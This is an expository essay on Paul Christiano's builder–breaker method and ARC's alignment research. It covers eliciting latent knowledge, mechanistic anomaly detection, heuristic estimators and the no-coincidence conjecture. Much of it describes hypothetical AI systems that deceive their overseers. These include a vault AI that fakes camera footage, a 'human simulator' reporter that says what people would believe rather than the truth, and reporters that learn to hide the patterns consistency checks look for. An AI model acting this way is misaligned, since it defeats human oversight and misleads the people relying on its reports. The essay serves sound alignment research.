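Christiano uses extreme cases, such as a neural network that simulates the world atom by atom, because an algorithm that works in every plausible situation must also work in simple and extreme ones, which are easier to reason about. He doesn't expect real networks to work this way. He also doesn't need to know what future AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive, because an algorithm that works in a very wide range of stories has a good chance of working in whatever happens. Christiano and colleagues add that a strategy that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another.

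Christiano thinks such unrealistic models can be informative, though many people doubt it, because powerful systems will probably take steps similar to logical deduction or updating on evidence, even if the whole is messy. He knows of no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. A bigger model is more likely to contain some neurons that people can easily understand, but people are less likely to understand every part of it. The models in his stories still have to be capable, so he rejects any story that depends on a system too weak to understand roughly what people want.

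Another commenter doubted that fast iteration makes the problem easier, because an algorithm has to survive every plausible story, and showing that it does may require understanding its behaviour after all. The commenter also worried that solutions to toy cases would fail on practical ones. Christiano answered that researchers are a long way from an algorithm that handles even the toy cases, so they can iterate quickly for a while. He suspects that such an algorithm would have the right basic shape, but says it is an open question how close it would be to one that works. His argument therefore supports discarding algorithms on paper more than it supports trusting one that survives.

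### When is a failure story plausible?

The method becomes ordinary paranoia if any physically possible disaster counts as a plausible story, but it is no longer about the worst case if only likely disasters count. Christiano thinks he doesn't have to draw a firm line between these two standards. He would be satisfied if the most plausible story he could find became less and less plausible, until it was obviously far-fetched.

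Shah liked the general method but asked how Christiano decides that a story is good enough to send him back to designing algorithms. Christiano said that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Shah then described a story that seems to meet this low standard for every algorithm. Developers fail to consider some circumstance when they train a model, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they missed. When that circumstance occurs, the model does something unsafe. Because nobody can think of everything, this story appears to rule out every algorithm, including any good ones.

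Christiano replied that he does start with something like this, but then asks what the rule of thumb is and why it would lead the model to kill people in that circumstance. He tries to name a model that behaves well in training and becomes dangerous later. Then he tries to refute the story, perhaps by finding another model that does even better in training or that gradient descent would find more easily. If he can't, he adds more detail. He can't specify a billion parameters, so after a limited number of attempts he accepts that the story seems plausible enough.

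He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah did not think the two of them disagreed about the method, but he didn't feel able to use it himself because he couldn't reproduce Christiano's intuitions about which stories count.

Two Breakers with different intuitions could reach opposite verdicts on the same algorithm, which is a real weakness in a research method. But the details of a counterexample at least give them something definite to argue about. Christiano, for example, dropped the atomic simulation for a reason anyone can check. Christiano and colleagues say it should always be possible to make a vague counterexample more precise, just as a mathematician may leave a proof informal when they expect someone could formalize it. Shah's general story doesn't meet this requirement until someone says what the model has learned.

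### Two ways to win

The method succeeds if it produces a precise algorithm that nobody can break. Christiano would then implement it and see how it works in practice. He expects this applied work to take orders of magnitude more investment than the theory. For instance, researchers might have to measure whether the aligned version of a training problem costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the original.

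He also counts it as a victory if he can combine his failure stories into a general account of why alignment may be impossible. Such an account could identify the extra assumptions any working approach would need. One commenter sketched a possible version for schemes that rely on helper models. A helper has to be capable enough to be useful, but simple enough for people to be sure it is safe without using other helpers. If no model is both, researchers will at some point train a dangerous helper and have nothing to check it with. The commenter noted that evolution doesn't seem to have produced a creature that was both on the way from the first mammal to humans. A Builder could still use the sketch as a description of what to look for, since it doesn't show that such a helper is impossible.

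Christiano attributes the optimism behind his estimate of 25 to 50 percent largely to "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and says it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. One intuition is that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find a clear reason why they can't. Another is that modern machine learning relies mostly on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales.

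Christiano also has a strong sense that egregious misalignment should be avoidable. A commenter objected that such misalignment is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody can yet write code that avoids it. Christiano compared it to a malicious file that makes a computer record every keystroke when unzipped. That outcome is also in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures, but he thinks programmers should be able to prevent it by writing their code correctly.

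Many others are less hopeful. Christiano told Filan that some critics, including both people at MIRI and people who think experiments matter more than theory, expect him to spend years without making progress and then give up. He thought he would pretty much know by the end of 2022 whether the work was going anywhere.

### Is there a precise problem underneath?

Failing to break an algorithm would not literally prove it safe, because people may have overlooked a story of how it could fail. Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography, asked what else Christiano would want before anyone let such a system become potentially superintelligent. Christiano's answer included proving whichever key properties can be proved and testing the system on inputs chosen to cause trouble. He would also make the training as bad as the conditions of the safety argument allow, then test the resulting system extensively.

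The problem itself is also imprecise, which Christiano considers a good reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. A computer scientist can fully specify a hard case for an algorithm by listing every point and connection in a graph, but nobody can specify a story about the world that completely. Still, Christiano feels that there is "some precise problem here that we are groping towards".

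His precedent is modern cryptography. Its founders began by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. Semantic security requires, roughly, that an encrypted message not help any practical attacker work out anything about the original. Unlike zero mutual information, the definition accounts for the attacker's limited computing power.

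Dai had drawn the opposite lesson from cryptography, which made him much more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on practical systems, and that the main problem is that people don't prioritize security enough. He acknowledged that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

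## What did builder–breaker find on eliciting latent knowledge?

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary vault with a diamond in it to study the mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones in their report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery, which an AI system operates to protect the diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery. Like the system in the story of the hacked cameras, the AI system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video people are expected to rate highly. A part of the system called the predictor generates these videos from earlier footage and the planned actions.

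Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera pointing at a picture of it. The two videos look the same, so they get the same rating. The owner could install more cameras or send someone to look, but a capable enough system might fool the new cameras too, or stop the visitor and forge the visitor's report. Christiano and colleagues would prefer to avoid an arms race between owners and their own security systems.

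"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor instead. The predictor could hardly have predicted the footage correctly unless something in its calculations reflected the picture in front of the lens. A reporter, a part of the system with access to those calculations, learns to answer questions about them. The owner can then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without understanding the trick.

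The questions are deliberately mundane. Suppose a person asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. If someone has swapped it for a copy, it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. That explanation would also be false if someone had replaced the chair one splinter at a time, even though people could argue about whether it was still the same chair. The Breaker has to find a case where the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer even though the model understands the question and uses the right answer to make its prediction.

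Christiano and colleagues think true answers to such questions might be enough for people to direct a powerful AI system safely. A person could use those answers to judge which possible version of themselves, a day from now, they would most trust with further decisions. That version could choose a later one, and so on, until somebody wise enough decides what the far future should be like. This would avoid defining human values in advance, though it assumes that an AI system can keep people safe while they deliberate.

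### Two reporters with the same training score

The simplest way to train a reporter is to let a weak AI system operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. They answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger system makes plans that people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues look for a counterexample by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows between them, plus a rule for how probable each value of a variable is, given the values of the variables that point to it. Someone who observes a few of the variables can infer the probable values of the rest. This case is deliberately simple, like the atomic simulation.

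The desired reporter is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, the predictor may have a variable recording what is at each point in space, while people may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks which human description fits them.

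In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the reporter to worry about is the human simulator, which takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | A person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
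| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows. Both reporters get a perfect score on these cases, so the score does not push gradient descent toward the direct translator over the other reporter.

Mistakes in the labels also favor the human simulator. If people label 10,000 videos and miss one theft, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,999. One remedy is to penalize an answer only when people are confident it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they had no method that reliably found the direct translator even with perfect labels.

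### Better-informed labellers

In this scheme, people produce all the labels by judging videos and actions, so the Builder looks for labels that are correct even when an ordinary viewer would be wrong.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. A viewer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the footage is real. A reporter that simulates the viewer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

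The Breaker responds with a better simulator, which still uses only human concepts but checks for all hundred flaws. It matches the operator's labels, then misses an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The Builder can give the operator AI assistants that do experiments and explain new facts. The Breaker responds with the same argument that defeated iterated amplification, that gradient descent may learn some things with less compute than the assistants need to explain them. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold might take much less compute than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The new bad reporter simulates a person who has learned everything the assistants could teach with a competitive amount of compute. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a Builder could undermine this counterexample by showing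 that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

Imitative generalization is meant to close that gap, but it fails for the reason Christiano had already found. The best model for people to adopt may have no variable for "diamond", and they may then be able to label only the footage.

Christiano and colleagues compare these people to the inhabitants of a simulated universe whose creators hand them its code. Discovering the code themselves might have taken the inhabitants tens of thousands of years, but locating themselves in it might take perhaps only a few years. The right match might seem obvious once they saw it. A Builder still has to specify how they would recognize the right match in any model they might receive. Without that rule, a search for a reporter that gives plausible answers may just find the human simulator again.

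The team worried that a model might use concepts that are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones and have no short explanation. This worried them more than a model that reasons about atoms where humans reason about everyday objects.

### A penalty on complexity

Better data alone had not separated the two reporters, so the Builder proposed adding a training penalty for some feature of a reporter's internal structure. If two reporters answer the training questions equally well, training should then favour the one with the smaller penalty.

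An obvious approach is to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works. The direct translator sounds shorter, because it only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms.

Whether it is shorter depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor models individual cells, but the people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block. They explain the changing numbers with objects that sit still, flicker or move.

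Suppose people recognize five kinds of object, and their rules for how these objects behave take 2,000 bits to write down. The human simulator has to contain those rules. The direct translator has to contain a picture of each object so it can find the object on the grid. If each object fills a square n cells wide and its picture takes one bit per cell, the five pictures take 5n² bits.

| Width of each object | Direct translator | Human simulator | Penalty selects |
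|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cells | 500 bits | 2,000 bits | Direct translator |
| 20 cells | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | Neither |
| 100 cells | 50,000 bits | 2,000 bits | Human simulator |

The people's rules might get a little longer as the objects get bigger, but much more slowly than the pictures do. A heavier penalty doesn't help either, because doubling it for both reporters still leaves the shorter one with the lower penalty.

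The Builder could train a separate reporter for each kind of object. Each direct translator would then need only one picture, of n² bits, while a human simulator would still need most of the people's model to answer well. The penalty would select the right reporter for objects up to 44 cells wide and the wrong one for anything wider. This is an improvement, but it doesn't meet the worst-case standard, because the Breaker can always choose a bigger object. Complexity in the physical world has some limit, but nobody knows whether the threshold lies above it.

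### Penalties on how the reporter computes

The next proposal penalizes computation time. To answer even a simple question, the human simulator has to infer what probably caused the footage, which can be very hard. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so the direct translator may only have to look up the answer.

In a large enough predictor, looking up the answer can be slow. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the answer depends on one in every hundred of them. The direct translator then has to examine 10¹¹ variables. If the human simulator can reach a person's conclusion in 10⁹ steps, it is a hundred times faster, so the penalty selects the simulator.

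The Builder could respond with training questions that are hard for the human simulator but easy for the direct translator. A question about an encrypted message would be hard for the human simulator, but the predictor might not be able to decrypt the message either, so the direct translator might also fail. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some cleverly chosen set of questions would work, and they considered this counterexample much less decisive than the earlier ones.

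Another proposal uses the fact that the predictor computes the predicted video last. An honest answer about the diamond should depend on earlier calculations about the diamond itself, while the human simulator needs the predicted video. The Builder therefore penalizes the reporter for its own computation plus all the computation needed to produce the variables it uses. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears an hour later. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens. The human simulator also needs the prediction of whether the screen will tear, because people will notice the theft only if it does.

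To beat this penalty, the Breaker describes a case in which the predictor can determine what people will believe before it can determine what is true. Suppose a thief disables the camera at minute two and plans to take the diamond at minute eight, but only if nobody can find out. At minute two, the predictor can already infer that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without causing a wrong answer, the penalty favors it.

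The Builder also tries penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in another predictor. The human simulator needs only the videos and actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

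A bad reporter can get around this by memorizing its predictor and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. It then works with only one predictor while still simulating a human. Memorizing a complicated predictor would make the reporter long, and a complexity penalty would select against it. But some enormous predictors have short descriptions, so memorizing them would add little length. The Game of Life has only three rules however large its grid is, and a model of physics can apply the same few laws to every atom.

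Christiano and colleagues noted that a predictor of the real world also needs information about which starting conditions are likely, including that rooms tend to contain people, and that this information may be very hard to describe briefly. They doubted that this complication would rescue the proposal but didn't consider the question settled.

### Checks across many cases

The last proposal in the main sequence compares a reporter's answers in different situations. Even if each answer looks reasonable on its own, people may notice a suspicious pattern across them.

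Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Over a range of plans, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a separate 1 percent chance of tampering with the sensors so that everything looks fine. Some of these plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. People can see this access but think it is harmless, while the predictor has learned that it corrupts the camera. For these plans, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49 percent, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time, while people would expect 2 percent.

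The human simulator has to explain all this safe-looking footage in human terms. People consider a successful defence and tampering equally likely, so it reports each in about 25 percent of cases. Either one is enough to explain the footage, so it reports both in less than 1 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent if the two were independent. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases and a successful defence in 1 percent, with no unusual correlation between them. Penalising the unusual negative correlation therefore favours the direct translator.

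This is the most promising of the proposals, because a bad reporter has no access to the other cases people will compare with the one it is answering. In a related result from complexity theory, a weak checker can verify far more by questioning two powerful witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two struggle to keep a false story consistent.

The Breaker replies that a reporter could learn to look consistent by starting with the human simulator's answers, finding the correlations that would give it away, and adjusting its answers to hide them. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, and getting it from the full predictor would be slow. But the reporter might instead use an intermediate model only slightly better than the human one. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, the intermediate model is twice the size of the human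 model, while the predictor is 10¹² times its size. If running a model takes time in proportion to its size, the reporter could run the intermediate model a million times with 1/500,000 of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

They also argue that some way of cheating probably always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks alone would determine the truth. But they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some check might still give the direct translator a large advantage. Nobody had shown that a reporter could learn the cheating strategy, or described the strategy in enough detail to measure how much work it would take.

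### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the Builder. Under the rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

Entrants had to deal with all the known difficulties at once. They had to assume that the predictor was enormous but had a short description, that the direct translation was long and slow, that the human model was easy to simulate, and that the predictor might work out what people would believe before it worked out the truth. Or they could argue that some of these conditions were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

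The list also ruled out some ways of exposing tampering after the fact. Telling the vault to pick up the diamond and watching what happens won't expose tampering if the attacker has disconnected both the machinery and the camera and replaced them with a convincing simulation. Learning the early signs of tampering from cases that people caught won't help if undetectable tampering begins in a completely different way. ARC's general strategy was to look for a model that does exactly what its training rewards. If a proposal rewards answers that pass a certain test, the Breaker can describe a reporter that chooses its answers to pass that test.

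The first round brought 30 distinct proposals from 25 people. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight people shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and the average prize, excluding honourable mentions, was about $7,800.

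The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that most submissions explored approaches the organizers had also considered, and that the proposals converged more than they had expected. The organizers could sort about 90 percent of the submissions into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. Proposals in one family trained the reporter to be useful to a second AI system. Those in another tried to recognize a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts people's behaviour.

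This convergence is some evidence that the original team hadn't missed an easy solution. It is weaker evidence that no solution exists, because the entrants had all read the same report's proposals and had only a few weeks to improve on them. ARC also both played the Breaker and made the final decision on prizes, though entrants could dispute counterexamples they thought implausible.

### From counterexamples to experiments

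The counterexamples describe what could go wrong in some possible model, so they don't show how often it goes wrong in real ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, an early experiment by the research group EleutherAI, tested a much easier version of the problem. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They looked for the correct answer inside the model with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The probes usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers.

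A linear probe is a very short reporter, so its success suggests that direct translation was simple in these models, at least for these questions. This would correspond to the top row in the table of Game of Life objects. The result is encouraging, but it comes from an earlier generation of language models. The researchers also already knew the right answers, so they could discard a probe that didn't work. The owner of the SmartVault can't do this for a theft that nobody can detect.

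Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers can find a single neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room, if there is one, and check how it relates to other neurons. But if the right interpretation is more complicated than the network, a search can easily turn up the structure researchers hope to find even when it isn't there. They then need a rule for choosing among interpretations, which is much the same problem as choosing a penalty for reporters. Experiments can show whether familiar concepts remain easy to find as models become more capable, but researchers can score a reporter directly only on questions they can answer.

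### What remained undecided

At first, the team thought the central difficulty was finding any training target that would select the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they published, they thought several of their penalties could do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure whether the problem had a fundamental difficulty or just many technical ones. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

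I think the counterexamples support this uncertainty better than they support optimism or despair. The complexity penalty fails only if direct translation is complicated, and the time penalty only if it is slow compared with simulating a human. To defeat several penalties together, a Breaker needs a predictor that meets all of their failure conditions at once. The Game of Life meets many of these conditions, but it doesn't settle whether a predictor of the real world could meet them all.

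Christiano and colleagues also left out a potentially harder case. A predictor might contain its own learning process, which builds a new model with knowledge of its own. The reporter would then have to solve ELK again inside the predictor, and training might teach the reporter to use an inner human simulator. They were so unsure how hard this would be that they couldn't say whether the problem of mismatched concepts was 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

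If the ELK team had been given a powerful AI system with little time to prepare, they would have trained many reporters with different data and penalties, and treated a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. This needs only one reporter to notice each problem. But if every reporter simulates a human, they will all miss the same theft. The team also expected the approach to fail for large models that contain their own learning or planning processes.

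The approach that most excited the team was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute ten to be there at minute eleven. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because something in the predictor links the diamond's position at one moment to its position at the next. The human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for stories that people would find consistent. If training could reward only the first kind of reason, it would be much harder for a bad reporter to pass. But the team had no good definition of a "reason", and without one they couldn't turn the idea into an algorithm.

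## Did the search for counterexamples lead back to definitions?

The ELK team finished its report without a good definition of a "reason", and ARC has spent much of its time since then looking for one.

### Detecting a change of reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to flag an output that a model produces for a different reason than it did in training. In the SmartVault example, developers might start with cases where they are confident that nobody tampered with the cameras. In these cases, the predictor predicts footage of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe. For a new plan, it may predict the same footage because a thief will put a picture in front of the lens. If developers could detect this change in the reason, they could reject the plan without translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms.

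Suppose a vault has three sensors, and each reads "safe" in half of the training cases. Unrelated sensors would all agree in a quarter of the cases, but these almost always agree because each responds to the diamond. Now suppose they all read "safe" for a new plan, and would still do so if someone deleted the part of the predictor that connects them through the diamond. The explanation for their agreement in training doesn't cover this case, so a detector should flag the plan.

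To build the detector, someone has to decide what counts as an explanation. "Something makes the sensors agree" covers every training case, but it also covers a thief who tampers with all three sensors. A list of the training cases covers only those cases, so a detector that relied on it would flag every new plan. The right explanation is somewhere between these in generality, and a program can't search for it without a more exact definition of an explanation.

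In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also looks for ways the plan could fail. It considers pairs of mechanisms that are different in kind but that no efficient procedure can tell apart, and gives reasons to think such pairs are possible in theory. If a real diamond and a perfect fake were such a pair, no practical detector could reveal that one had been swapped for the other. ARC grants that a contrived example may interest only theorists, but it still counts as a counterexample under a worst-case standard.

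The plan has not advanced much since. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a recent overview, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that the hope seems sensible in English but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He speaks only for himself and says many colleagues remain optimistic, but the work has mostly been set aside for now.

### Best guesses without proofs

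A proof is one kind of formal reason, but ARC expects proofs about the behaviour of large neural networks to be impossible, so it turned to the arguments mathematicians use for claims they believe but can't prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to make one family of these arguments exact.

Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Between 10,000 and 10,100, roughly one number in nine is prime. If whether x is prime has nothing to do with whether x + 2 is, then about one number in 85 should start a pair, and the range should contain about one pair, though it actually contains four. This guess follows the presumption of independence, the rule that when we have no information about how two things are related, we estimate the probability of both by multiplying their separate probabilities.

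Someone may later notice a relation that changes the estimate. For example, every prime above two is odd, so if x is such a prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The same rule also predicts about one pair of primes in the range that differ by one, but there are none, because one number in each such pair is even.

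Fermat's last theorem for cubes is a less obvious case. The rule predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, though only about three with a and b up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. But an algebraic formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions to start from, there are no solutions, and the estimated probability of one falls from 1 to 0.

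Christiano and colleagues call a program that reasons like this a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about the quantity, and returns a best guess. A proof checker stays silent until somebody gives it a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator always has an answer and revises it as arguments come in. They list six properties that a good one should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
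- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If somebody can prove that X is at least zero, there is an argument that keeps its estimate of X at or above zero, whatever other arguments it receives.
- An irrelevant argument doesn't change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change its estimate.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is its estimate of X times its estimate of Y.

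The conditions about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities are informal because they depend on what counts as "irrelevant" or as a "reason", which had not been defined. Mechanistic anomaly detection needed the same definition. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

### A worked estimate

They propose logical circuits as a simple place to look for one. A circuit combines bits, each 0 or 1, through gates. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. In their example, with three input bits, treating every gate as independent gives 30/64, or about 47 percent, while the true answer is 2/8, or 25 percent.

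In one circuit with these numbers, a shared gate S outputs 1 if the first and third bits differ. Gate A outputs 1 if S does and at least one of the first two bits is 1. Gate B outputs 1 if S does and at least one of the last two bits is 1. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of A and B does.

S outputs 1 half the time, and two random bits include at least one 1 three quarters of the time, so A and B each get a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If A and B were independent, exactly one of them would output 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. Each argument about how the gates are related changes the estimate:

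| What the estimator has noticed | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| A and B both need S | 0.188 |
| Also, when S is 1, exactly one of A and B outputs 1 if the middle bit is 0, and neither does so alone if it is 1 | 0.25 |

Noticing the shared gate makes the estimate much better but pushes it below the true value. A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose that A, B and C are now three numbers, each either +1 or −1, and that the estimator guesses 0 for their sum. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the correct proof moved the estimate further from the true value. Because of this counterexample, Christiano and colleagues didn't require every argument to improve the estimate. They add that someone who chose arguments to mislead the estimator would usually succeed.

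### Breaking the estimators

Christiano and colleagues also looked for counterexamples to particular estimators. One candidate takes proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds and returns the midpoint. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more about them, this estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four quantities always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

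Another candidate passes averages through a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers. If z is a random number from a standard bell curve, its average is 0. The estimator treats the two factors in z × z as independent, so it puts the average of their product at 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1. Tracking the covariance between every pair of values fixes this, but the work grows with the square of the number of gates. The team therefore tried tracking only the relations marked as important in an argument. The resulting estimator can give a negative average for the square of a real number, even though such a square is never negative, so it violates the requirement about proofs.

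This is builder–breaker with a definition in place of a training algorithm. The Builder proposes an exact definition of "best guess in light of the arguments", and the Breaker looks for a quantity on which it gives an absurd answer. Failures are clearer here than in ELK, because a negative estimate for the average of a square is wrong regardless of anyone's intuitions about which stories are plausible. Rejecting an estimator for accepting a bad argument is harder, since nobody has defined a bad argument either. Christiano and colleagues proposed using cases like the twin primes, where any large change to the estimate would astonish mathematicians. They also planned to keep a private set of test cases, because someone could write the expected answers to a fixed list into the estimator.

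*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If an estimator can predict that its estimate will be ten too low, it should already have raised the estimate by ten.

The ELK counterexamples were only one motive for this work. The 2022 paper cites a paper on probability and mathematics that Christiano wrote in 2014, years before ELK. The counterexamples seem to have provided a new use for an interest that already existed.

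### The no-coincidence principle

Anomaly detection also depends on the network's behavior having an explanation. A network that predicts text well might do so through millions of unrelated accidents, and then there would be no explanation to compare with a new case. ARC believes this doesn't happen, based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, most mathematicians would expect someone to find out why.

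The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this belief into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which no two inputs give the same output. Take a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit rearranged its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output ending in ten zeros, so the expected number that do is about a thousand. The probability that none does would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

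Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has it for some reason, which an efficient program, called a verifier, can check. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a verifier that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and runs in time polynomial in their size. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept, while for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

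ARC reached the reversible version after dropping two others. The first used circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence to explain was that the output is always 1. That failed because many natural kinds of random circuit almost always have constant outputs, so the coincidence isn't surprising. A verifier could also cheat by trying a few random inputs and accepting if the output was 1 each time. The second version used circuits with twice as many inputs as outputs, and the coincidence was that they never output all zeros. Sampling is no longer an easy way to cheat, since inputs that produce all zeros may be too rare to find, but the problem with random circuits remains. The reversible version seems to avoid both problems, though ARC says it would revise it again if somebody found another easy way to cheat.

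One difficulty is that people can always find coincidences if they look for enough of them. Jacob Hilton of ARC answers that the principle takes into account how many bits it takes to describe each one. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of happening, about ten will happen, and those ten need no explanation.

The conjecture remains open. If "99 percent" were changed to "100 percent", it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an open question about whether short proofs always exist for a certain class of statements. *A computational no-coincidence principle* suggests that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker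 form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily strong versions of itself, so refuting any of those versions would refute the conjecture or the assumption. In *refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes, a researcher guesses that the principle holds for many roughly compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general.

ARC says that refuting the conjecture might make it stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction. This makes the conjecture easier to argue about than the informal belief. A proof would help less than a refutation, because the verifier might accept advice that can't naturally be read as an explanation, and because trained networks are very different from reversible circuits.

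### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a goal that doesn't require a definition of "explanation." ARC's *Competing with sampling* begins with a simple alignment scheme in which developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs and train a model to produce them as rarely as possible. This requires knowing how often catastrophes happen. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. The overall probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so developers would need about 10¹⁸ random tests to measure it. If they know about the three conditions, they can measure each separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results.

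ARC calls its new conjecture the matching sampling principle. Suppose the goal is to estimate the average output of a network M, with tolerance ε. Averaging M's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an average squared error of ε² times the variance of M's output. With ε = 0.1, for example, 100 runs bring the squared error down to 1 percent of the variance. ARC conjectures that each kind of network has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, given a short explanation of the particular network. The estimator has to be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it works from the network's structure. ARC hopes that an estimator that only matches sampling on the hardest networks would easily beat sampling on trained ones, because trained networks have more structure to exploit.

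The original version had a flaw, which ARC describes in the same post. The explanation could just state the average output, and the estimator could copy it. ARC fixed this by giving the network a second input, c, and requiring good estimates on average over random values of c. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages, one for each value of c. That is far too many to list in an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's description.

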